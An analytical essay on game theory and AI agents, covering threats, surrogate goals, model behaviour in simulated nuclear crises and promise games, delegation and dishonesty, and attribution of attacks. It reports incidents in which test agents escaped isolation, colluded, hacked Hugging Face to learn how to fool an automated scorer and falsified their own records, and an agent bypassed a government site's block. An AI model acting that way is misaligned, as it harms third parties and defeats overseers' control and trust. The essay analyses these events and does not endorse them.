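Operators whose agents may fail to agree can still try to make failure less damaging. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied what they call safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to agents' instructions that leave every operator at least as well off, however the agents would have played the original game. One version gives an agent a surrogate goal by telling it to treat a harmless substitute as the target of threats.

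Suppose an attacker's agent threatens to destroy a database worth 100 unless the defender's agent pays 10. The defender's agent pays in 80% of cases and the attacker carries out the threat in the rest, so the defender loses 28 on average. The defender then tells its agent to treat the deletion of a worthless file exactly as it would treat the loss of the database. If the attacker threatens the file instead, it still collects 8 on average, but the defender's average loss falls to 8. The defender is better off whenever the agents fail to agree and no worse off when they agree, so nobody has to predict how often they will fail.

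The agent must pay to save the file as often as it would have paid to save the database. If it paid less often, the attacker would go back to threatening the database, and if it paid more often, threats would become more profitable. DiGiovanni counts safe Pareto improvements among the most promising ways to reduce conflict between AI systems, and lists extra training as a possible way to give a model a surrogate goal.

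The attacker also has to believe the surrogate goal is real, and the defender has a reason to fake it. Once the attacker is threatening a worthless file, the defender would do better to refuse every demand and save the remaining 8. An attacker that can't rule out a hidden instruction to refuse will threaten the database instead.

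## How language models threaten, bluff and read signals

The theory assumes that each player chooses whatever serves it best and expects the other side to do the same. Most AI agents today run on language models, which learn from human writing and may not play this way. Researchers have therefore tested these models in simulated crises and simple games.

The best-known early tests date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for rival nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all five escalated early on. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models a year later. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in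 a crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

### A nuclear crisis in 21 games

Those tests measured how far models escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) also recorded what models said they would do. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. One state had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army and a leader whom the briefing called unpredictable. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

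Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do. It chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see. Both sides moved at once. Whoever acted higher on the ladder gained territory, and a lead of 5 points ended the game. Choices at the nuclear levels carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

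The results below leave out wins in the games that models played against themselves:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

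Overall, actions matched signals about 70% of the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time at the low end of the ladder, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne thinks Claude built up trust to exploit it later. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter account, quotes Claude explaining one such move with the words "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation", so at least some of the mismatches look deliberate.

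Part of the pattern may come from how Payne counted an action as matching a signal, which was whenever the two were within 50 points of each other. The options for conventional war are about 10 points apart, but most of those for nuclear war are 100 or more apart. A model could announce border incursions (50), strike deep inside the other country (90) and still count as truthful. A model that announced it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) and then took the next step up, a test explosion (250), did not count as truthful. Sorting the results by action has a similar effect, because few signals are higher than an action near the top of the ladder and many are lower. Claude did understate many of its most aggressive moves, but there is less evidence that it was especially honest about the minor ones.

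The rival also saw each signal only on the following turn, together with the action that went with it, so the sender could not use a signal to warn the rival about the move it described. Signals could still affect the sender's reputation, and a conditional threat could refer to later turns.

### What a deadline changed

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when a game had a deadline. Its average action was at 78 on the ladder, within conventional war, without a deadline and at 200 with one. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and used a nuclear weapon. The theory predicts this kind of behaviour near the end of a game. In Selten's chain-store game, too, a reputation loses its value once there are no later rounds.

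A rival that reasoned backwards from the deadline would have expected the change, but GPT-5.2's rivals often did not. In one game, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear strike on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional attack. On turn 19, Gemini predicted another conventional attack, and GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. Payne describes this as exploiting a reputation for restraint, but GPT-5.2's signal that turn had announced exactly that campaign. Gemini could not see the signal in time, and a warning before the attack might have changed its prediction.

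An accident then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war. According to Payne's main text, this happened to GPT-5.2 twice, and only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately, but four of his footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose it. The main text is probably right. It gives the level GPT-5.2 selected each time, other footnotes match it, and GPT-5.2's stated reasons describe strikes on military targets only. Payne's shorter account also counts a couple of accidents and one deliberate choice. The discrepancy matters because Payne infers that training left GPT-5.2 with a limit that even a deadline did not remove. Two games are weak evidence for that, and he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm the role of training.

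It's also unclear how much of the change was due to the deadlines, because Payne used them only in certain scenarios, which also differed from the rest in other ways. In one, he warned the models of an imminent nuclear attack and told them that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, he told them that the rival was plotting to overthrow the government and that "all options must be considered". The games without a deadline were about alliances and rising powers. Payne mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which GPT-5.2 had no enforced deadline and held back, but he doesn't list that scenario among the open-ended ones.

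The number of games is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins were spread at random across its 12 games against other models, there would be a 3% chance that none fell in the four open-ended games. That would be fairly strong evidence if Payne had set out to test this one difference, but he was looking for many kinds of patterns.

### Did threats fail?

Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. He counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The rival de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them, and stayed at the same level or escalated after the other 73%. But staying at the same level may be a success if the threat was meant to stop the rival from going further rather than to make it withdraw. The count also needs a comparison with turns without threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, often without acting on them, so the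 result mostly describes how rivals responded to one model.

Rivals de-escalated even less often after actual nuclear strikes. The main text gives the rate as 18%, but an appendix gives it as 14% (4 out of 28).

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict. This conclusion rests on one game per model, in which the model played against itself. The two Claudes rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but in 40 turns they went no further than stating that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The two Geminis, which did not trust each other, reached the nuclear options on the first turn. How a player is expected to act seems to matter more than how credible it is. Rivals believed GPT-5.2 when it signalled restraint, and they took advantage of it.

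No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option any model chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which models chose 45 times, about 7% of the time. Payne finds the lack of concessions alarming, but his scoring gave a player trying to win little reason to concede, because the side that acted lower on the ladder lost territory. The scenarios also included warnings that backing down would lose the leader allies or invite new challenges. In the running game, an irresolute defender yields because it would lose more by fighting. Payne's game had no comparable reward for avoiding a war, so it can't show whether models would refuse a concession that left them better off.

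The scoring may also have encouraged nuclear use, which occurred in 95% of the games. A threat to destroy cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Still, the long game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 shows that the rules did not force every model to escalate.

The models' handling of accidents is harder to attribute to the scoring. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts asked it to consider doing so. Rivals treated accidents as deliberate. An automated system that strikes by mistake could start a war in the same way, even if a language model on the other side had time to ask what had happened.

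### Tests on newer models

Newer versions have since replaced Payne's three models, as he expected. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight later ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more often when the prompt primed them for coercion, and much less when it stressed norms. Escalation here included economic pressure and harsher rhetoric, so the results are weak evidence about nuclear use, but they confirm that the framing of a crisis strongly affects models' behaviour.

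In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in several strategy scenarios. He found that even models aware of the risks could fall into a spiral of moves and countermoves, though he calls this evidence anecdotal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that Payne ran all his games in English, and asks whether another language's associations could make models more restrained. None of these studies repeats Payne's game, so they don't show whether the differences he found between Claude, GPT and Gemini have lasted.

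### Do models keep their word?

Simple games with known payoffs avoid some of these problems. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six such games. In one, the Diner's Dilemma, several people split a restaurant bill equally. Each person gains by ordering the expensive dish, because the others pay most of the extra cost, but if everyone orders it, they are all worse off than if everyone had ordered the cheap one. After the players announced what they would do, the researchers told a model what it and the others had announced, then asked what it would actually do. On average, the models broke their announcements in 56.6% of cases, with rates ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

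These broken promises don't show routine lying, because the models had not chosen the announcements. The researchers assigned every possible announcement in turn and told the models to maximise their payout. A player that ignored its announcement would break it half the time in the three games with two options, and five times in six in the three games with six options, or two-thirds of the time overall if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini's rate was 66.7%, as expected if the announcements had no effect on it. The lower average suggests that announcements had some influence on other models, but not much. Most models' stated reasoning also showed little sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

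In a second study, the models made their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, the models planned privately, announced a move in turn, and then chose one. How often they broke their word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
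| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort, so players gain by coordinating and have less reason to mislead each other. In the settings where models broke their word most often, they had already stated that intention in their private plans more than 90% of the time. The planning prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

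An agent can break its announcement without betraying the group. In the Diner's Dilemma, the five Llama agents usually announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 on average, almost the 3 they would get if everyone always ordered the cheap dish. The five copies of GPT-5.2 broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

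The models responded differently to each other's announcements. When one Llama played with four Claudes, it tended to order the cheap dish after they announced it, but the Claudes ordered the expensive one. Llama earned 0.02 per round and the Claudes 2.62, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both truthfully announced the expensive dish. They earned 2 throughout because neither had acted on the other's announcements.

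A promise can also fail because somebody talks the model out of it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) finds that larger models, and those that reason before answering, drop a promise when anyone directly tells them to. Smaller models keep a promise even after the person they made it to has released them from it. Schelling's rule was that the other party may cancel a promise but must not be able to cancel a threat. If an agent dropped its threats as easily, a challenger could tell it that it no longer had to fight, and then attack.

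### Signalling without words

Agents that are not allowed to talk could still signal in other ways. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-4o agents exchange ten numbers per round, with no meaning assigned to the numbers. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the numbers scored 0.39 on a randomness scale from 0 to 1 when agents had to communicate through them, compared with 0.96 when agents were told only to produce some numbers. Buscemi and colleagues see the lower score as evidence of structured signals.

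But a predictable message need not be informative. If every agent always sent ten ones, the score would be 0 and the message would reveal nothing, just as a threat reveals nothing if every defender makes it. A more useful test is whether the numbers changed how the agents played, and in the one-round games their effects were mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperative agent paired with a selfish one cooperated less when they exchanged decimal numbers, and also when they talked in English. Two selfish agents cooperated more when they talked, but not when they exchanged numbers. In Snowdrift, a version of chicken, no form of communication made a noticeable difference.

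The agents also had instructions to communicate, so the experiment doesn't show that they would invent signals on their own or signal through their moves. Payne's games come closer to testing whether models signal through their moves. His models seem to have learned something from what their rivals did. Rivals rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 43% of the time in open-ended games and 67% of the time in games with a deadline, where it acted on more of its threats.

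### Would unknown odds deter a machine?

Some defences of deliberate ambiguity assume that a challenger will plan for the worst when it does not know the odds. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether language models avoid unknown odds. The models could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls, or from one with 50 red and black balls in an unknown mix, for the same prize. Most models almost always chose the urn with the known mix, a far stronger preference than people typically show. The choices of one apparent exception, a small Olmo model, depended mostly on the order of the options.

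The test shows how consistently a model prefers known odds, not how much it would give up to get them, so it doesn't establish that ambiguity would work especially well against a machine. A model that gave the unknown urn a 49% chance of winning would choose the known one every time, and so would a model that gave it no chance. The models may also have learned the usual answer to Ellsberg's puzzle from their training text.

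In the running game, how strongly the challenger's model dislikes unknown odds can determine whether it attacks. Suppose it knows only that the chance of a fight is between 10% and 30%. It stays out if it treats that range as 25% or more, which means giving the worst case at least three-quarters of the weight. If it dislikes unknown odds only slightly, it might treat the range as 21% and attack. Researchers could measure the dislike by lowering the number of red balls in the known urn until the model switched to the unknown one.

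Gemini's record in Payne's games also gives little support for ambiguity. It described unpredictability as a strategy on 29% of its turns, and its rivals found it hard to predict. But it lost 8 of its 12 games against other models, and its rivals moved down the ladder after only one of its nine nuclear strikes. This is weak evidence because those rivals lost territory by holding back, whereas a challenger in the running game loses nothing by staying out.

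### Which of the theory's assumptions hold up

The assumption that players respond to incentives has the best support. The nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, but only 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. The theory can allow for that difference by counting concern for others as part of a player's payoff.

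GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also discounted non-binding messages, as the theory predicts, but Llama did not. A threat or assurance may therefore work on one model and fail on another, and an operator can't assume that the other side's model will interpret a message as its own would. There is less evidence that the models use backward induction. GPT-5.2 acted as if it understood the implications of the last turn, but its rivals didn't reliably predict that it would.

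The evidence fits worst with the assumption that each player has a fixed type, such as resolute or irresolute. Suppose a defender's model would fight 10% of the time in a crisis without a deadline and 90% of the time in one with a deadline. A challenger that tested a copy of the model without a deadline would expect to gain 6 by attacking. If the real crisis had a deadline, the challenger would lose 26 on average, and the defender would usually end up in a war that its model's readiness to fight should have prevented. To deter the challenger, the defender would have to show how its model behaves under the conditions of the actual crisis, and both sides would need to know which of those conditions affect whether it fights.

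## What operators tell their agents, and who is held responsible

An operator can be as vague with its own agent as with a rival. It can write a rule for every case, or it can set a goal and let the agent choose how to reach it. Experimental results on the two kinds of instruction seem to conflict. People who program an agent for a group task cooperate more than those who play in person, but people who only set an agent's goal cheat more than those who act for themselves.

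### Programming an agent to cooperate

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which groups of six people faced a problem that resembles climate policy. Each person started with 40 units of money and paid 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it. An equal share was 2 units per round, but anyone could keep more by paying less if the others made up the difference.

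Eight of the 12 groups that played without agents reached the target. So did 13 of the 15 groups in which each participant picked one of five ready-made agents to play all ten rounds. In another eight groups, participants set their agent's rules themselves, choosing what it would pay when the others' last contributions were above, at or below some threshold, and seven of these groups succeeded. With so few groups, the higher success rate with agents could be due to chance. If delegation had no effect, at least four of the seven failures would fall among the 12 groups without agents about 16% of the time.

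The same paper describes earlier experiments by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, which help to explain the result. People who programmed a machine to act for them in a social dilemma cooperated more and treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. Fairness increased just as much when people merely stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Deciding in advance seems to matter more than the machine. Someone who plans all ten rounds at once has the target in mind, and can't get angry and stop paying after a round in which the others paid little. Fernández Domingos and colleagues accordingly see delegation as a commitment device.

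The effect depends on the setting. In several negotiation and trading experiments they review, people wrote agents that bargained more selfishly than people usually do in person.

### Setting a goal without asking how

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which participants could earn more by cheating. They saw ten die rolls and were paid according to the number reported for each, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. They could write down what to report for each possible roll, choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from, or set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

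The table gives the approximate share of honest participants, which was nearly the same in two studies with about 1,400 people in total. The last column shows what the share would have been if people had chosen at random:

| Who or what reported | Honest | Honest by random choice |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | Near 0% |
| A program following written rules | 75% | Near 0% |
| A program trained on chosen examples | 50% | 33% |
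| A program with a goal dial | 15% | 14% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what people have to admit to themselves. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has plainly ordered a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has not, even if the program then lies. The figure for the dial should be read with some caution, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest, so moving it a single notch from there counted as cheating. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead.

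Most people now instruct AI agents in ordinary language, which had a smaller effect. About a quarter of the instructions people wrote for a language model asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with written rules, and people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people. But human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing reduced their earnings. The four language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in a similar task about evading tax. Those models are now old. The most effective safeguard was to end each instruction with an explicit ban on misreporting, which an operator would have to write separately for every task.

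The two lines of research are compatible because they vary different things. In the group task, planning ahead shows players that they may lose everything if the fund falls short. It reveals no such danger in the die task, where people who wrote explicit rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves. The agents in the group task also had definite rules or known patterns of behaviour, so their owners could not pretend not to know what the agents would do. Neither experiment shows how people would act in the group task if they could only set a dial between "help the group" and "maximize profit".

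A vague goal is also a poor threat, because an agent told only to minimise an irresolute operator's losses will yield. To deter anyone, the operator has to order the agent explicitly to fight.

Vagueness may protect operators from other people's blame as well as their own. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe an experiment by Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher in which people could punish unfair decisions. Delegation shifted the punishment to the delegate, so more people chose to delegate. The delegates, who had to bear the punishment, tended to choose fairer outcomes. When the delegate is software, the threat of punishment provides no such incentive unless the operator bears the punishment.

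### What an agent's act tells others

When an agent attacks somebody, its operator may have ordered the attack, the agent may have malfunctioned, or it may have chosen a means that nobody asked for. The victim often can't tell which. In Payne's simulated crises, the models treated their rivals' accidents as deliberate escalation, but a victim could also mistake a deliberate attack for an accident.

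Suppose a company has 1,000 competitors. Ten of them would order a break-in, and one of the other 990 has staff who would carry one out without orders. After a break-in, the company can be 91% sure (10 in 11) that somebody ordered it. Now suppose the competitors replace their staff with AI agents, and 30 of the 990 have agents that would break in unasked. The chance that somebody ordered the break-in falls to 25% (10 in 40), even if the company knows whose agents broke in.

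Suppose the company retaliates only when it is at least 50% likely that a competitor ordered the break-in. It would have retaliated after every break-in before, but now it never does. The ten competitors that order break-ins therefore face no retaliation, and others have less reason to hold back. The number of ordered break-ins could triple, to 30, before the company would retaliate again.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a similar problem for cyberattacks. In its model, several attackers may each attack a defender, who wants to retaliate only against the guilty but gets an imperfect signal of who attacked. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the example of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts attributed to the Chinese government. Rogue Chinese civilians or another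 country that had planted false traces could also have been responsible.

The model's main finding is that one suspect's aggression protects the others. Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and the evidence points to the right one 80% of the time. If both attack equally often, evidence against B is 80% likely to be right. If A attacks six times as often as B, most of the evidence against B comes from A's attacks, so it is right only 40% of the time. A victim that needs to be 50% sure no longer retaliates against B, so B has less reason to hold back. A 2018 version of the paper states the general result that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, they all do.

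The usual suspect may therefore be the wrong one to concentrate on. NSI (2019) published slides on the research that include the advice to aim retaliation at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, not the most aggressive ones. If suspect A would attack regardless and suspect B would respond to a threat, only threatening B prevents attacks. Wolitzky told MIT News that a government whose first instinct is always to blame Russia and China gives North Korea and Iran impunity. Agents that attack without orders resemble suspect A, because threatening their operator with retaliation does not stop them unless it makes the operator more careful.

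Detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the victim blames the wrong attacker. Suppose B attacks ten times a year and the victim correctly traces every attack. A attacks 15 times a year, but the victim notices none of these. Then the victim installs a system that detects A's attacks too, but attributes them to B. Only 40% of the attacks traced to B (10 in 25) now come from B, down from 100%, so the victim stops retaliating. B can raise its attacks to 15 a year before the victim is 50% sure that an attack traced to B came from B. The new system would have helped if it had identified A, or at least reported the extra attacks as coming from an unknown source.

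The victim could also commit to retaliating on weaker evidence. Baliga and colleagues find that committing in advance improves deterrence, but that the victim should not always commit to retaliating more after every signal. In the example with two suspects, a promise to act on evidence that is only 40% reliable might deter B. But the victim would keep punishing B for attacks by A, and if B stopped attacking, every punishment of B would be a mistake.

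### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. Agents in the test escaped their closed environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion into its systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one. The company reported the intrusion to the police. The post treats the operator as a hostile attacker and does not consider whether the intrusion was a test that had gone wrong.

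OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether its data were affected. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July. It linked its agents to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. If Hugging Face had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether it was responsible, OpenAI could have sincerely denied it and been wrong. This differs from the usual assumption in models of attribution that at least the attacker knows who attacked.

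In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded instead that they had attacked mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research studied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. They found that some 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce answers without solving the test's problems, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would check how they had found the answers.

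So the agents attacked another company because they misunderstood the exam they were taking. They recognised that the target was outside their task, and Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. An outsider could not have learned this from the intrusion, which looked like deliberate theft.

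METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, could remove non-public information, and provided the records. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and it relied for much of the reading on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. Its mandate did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI had responded well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still gives the search for solutions as a primary cause, alongside the agents' worries about the scorer. Neither account suggests that anyone ordered the attack.

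OpenAI's staff created the conditions for acts that the company describes as ones "that no human directed". They reduced the models' safeguards for the test and set 898 tasks, including 198 that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed, 93% came from those 198. Some agents also had an unusually large budget for reasoning, and the company found that earlier training had rewarded similar cheating. These conditions resemble a dial set to "maximize profit", although nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the agents to cheat, since cheating would only have made its test less informative.

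An internal team had also seen signs of the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings. The attack was therefore much better evidence of how well OpenAI controlled its agents than of what it intended.

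According to The Decoder, Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. As these incidents become more common, an operator that did give the order can more plausibly claim that its agent acted on its own.

### The email to Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *AI tog hackade myndighet* (Realtid) reports that the agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines and, when the site blocked its requests, bypassed the block. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. The government has found no evidence that the agent reached personal records.

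Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face breach. The company told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation first, but that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

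In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI went public a day after it identified its agents. In the Australian case, it took about four weeks to notify the victim. One difference is that Hugging Face already knew about its breach and was looking for the culprit, while the Australian authorities had noticed nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether an operator that stays silent is still investigating or hopes nobody will find out.

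An admission is better evidence of intent if it comes before anyone else has traced the act, because an operator that had ordered an attack would usually keep quiet for as long as it felt safe. Once somebody has exposed the attack, guilty and innocent operators will both call it an accident, so the claim no longer helps to tell them apart. OpenAI came forward before the government had discovered anything, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that the purpose was benign. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* quotes him as saying that there was no suggestion of foreign involvement. He objected strongly to the delay and to the way OpenAI had given notice, but the delay didn't make him doubt OpenAI's motives for the access. It did give him reason to doubt that OpenAI would warn him promptly next time.

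### Making operators answerable

Under strict liability, an operator pays for the harm its agents do, even if it meant no harm and was not careless. But laws against hacking usually require intent. Realtid cites the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who thinks politicians should apply existing hacking laws before they write new ones for AI. It also reports that Australia's inquiry will examine whether OpenAI can face prosecution. Prosecution may be difficult if the inquiry finds that nobody at OpenAI intended the access.

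The example of the company with 1,000 competitors shows how liability could make attacks informative again. Suppose a break-in costs the victim 100, and an operator can spend 1 on containing its agents, which reduces the risk of an unordered break-in from about 3% to 1%. If the operator pays only for break-ins it ordered, containment saves it nothing. Under strict liability, containment reduces its expected cost from 3 to 2, including the 1 it spends. If all 990 competitors that give no orders to break in contain their agents, their unordered break-ins fall from 30 to 10. Half of all break-ins are then ordered, and the victim again has grounds to retaliate. An operator that ordered a break-in also gains less by blaming its agent, because it pays for the damage either way.

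Operators would pay even when they had taken every reasonable precaution, and those that earned less than 2 from their agents would stop using them. Their stopping would be a real loss only if the agents also benefit people who don't pay for them. Liability has less effect on operators with little money. One that owns only 40 can't pay more than that, so spending 1 on containment saves it only 0.8 on average. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged less for well-contained agents.

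Agent identifiers would link each agent's actions to its operator. With reliable identifiers, Hugging Face could have learned whose agents it was dealing with several days before OpenAI did. But the agents had worked partly through other people's accounts, and some had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so they might have dropped or forged an identifier too. A forged identifier is worse than none if it leads the victim to blame an innocent operator, as the detection system did in the example with A and B. Even a perfect identifier shows only who the operator is. The company in the example with 1,000 competitors always knew that, and its confidence still fell to 25%.

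Identifiers would also reduce privacy, since others could track an operator's agents all day. The benefits in ordinary dealings are uncertain. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants treated a machine considerably better if they knew that a person would receive its earnings. However, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that participants often let a language model decide for them when others could not tell, and that this did not measurably lower payoffs.

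Prompt disclosure can conflict with strict liability. Suppose others would trace one hidden break-in in five. An operator that admits a break-in pays 100, while one that hides it pays 20 on average. Admission becomes the better choice only if the charge for a hidden break-in that is traced rises to at least 500. If damages were halved for operators that report at once, that charge would only have to be 250. But containment would then save these operators only 1 on average, which is what it costs, so they would stop paying for it if the discount were any larger. The victim would also recover only half of its loss.

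Harsh publicity has a similar effect. METR acknowledges that its report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers after serious incidents, and that this concern influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones.

Such investigations take time, and early accounts may be wrong. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face gave a motive that METR later disputed, but the victim did learn from it whose agents had attacked. A rule could therefore require operators to report their agents' involvement within days and give them weeks to explain it. Under that rule, OpenAI could have told Australia about the access in August and explained it in September.

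## Promises of restraint between AI developers and between states

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had to convince others that it had not meant to attack anyone. A state that may soon have far better AI than its rivals has to convince them that it will not use its advantage against them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine this problem for the United States, in case AI gives it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They say it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a rival government might believe it is, and might expect the United States to use it to end the rival's existence as an independent state, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". The rival might then start a war to prevent this.

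A promise of restraint could remove the reason for such a war, but it is harder to make credible than a threat, because the party that means to exploit its advantage gains most from being trusted. In the running game, by contrast, the resolute defender, whose message is true, has more to lose from an attack and so has more reason to give something up to send a signal.

### Fearon's game turned around

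In Fearon's game, a defender signals that it would fight. Patell and Guest invert it. State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, and State B does not. A chooses a signal, and B decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest solve the game in symbols, and these numbers fit their assumptions:

| Outcome | Restrained A | Aggressive A | B |
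|---|---|---|---|
| B starts a war | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| B waits, A exploits its advantage | 0 | +50 | −100 |
| B waits, A holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If A is restrained, it gains nothing by exploiting its advantage, so it holds back. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A is aggressive. B expects to lose 40 by waiting and 30 by going to war, so it starts a war, even though it thinks A is probably restrained. B would wait if it put the chance that A is aggressive at 30% or less.

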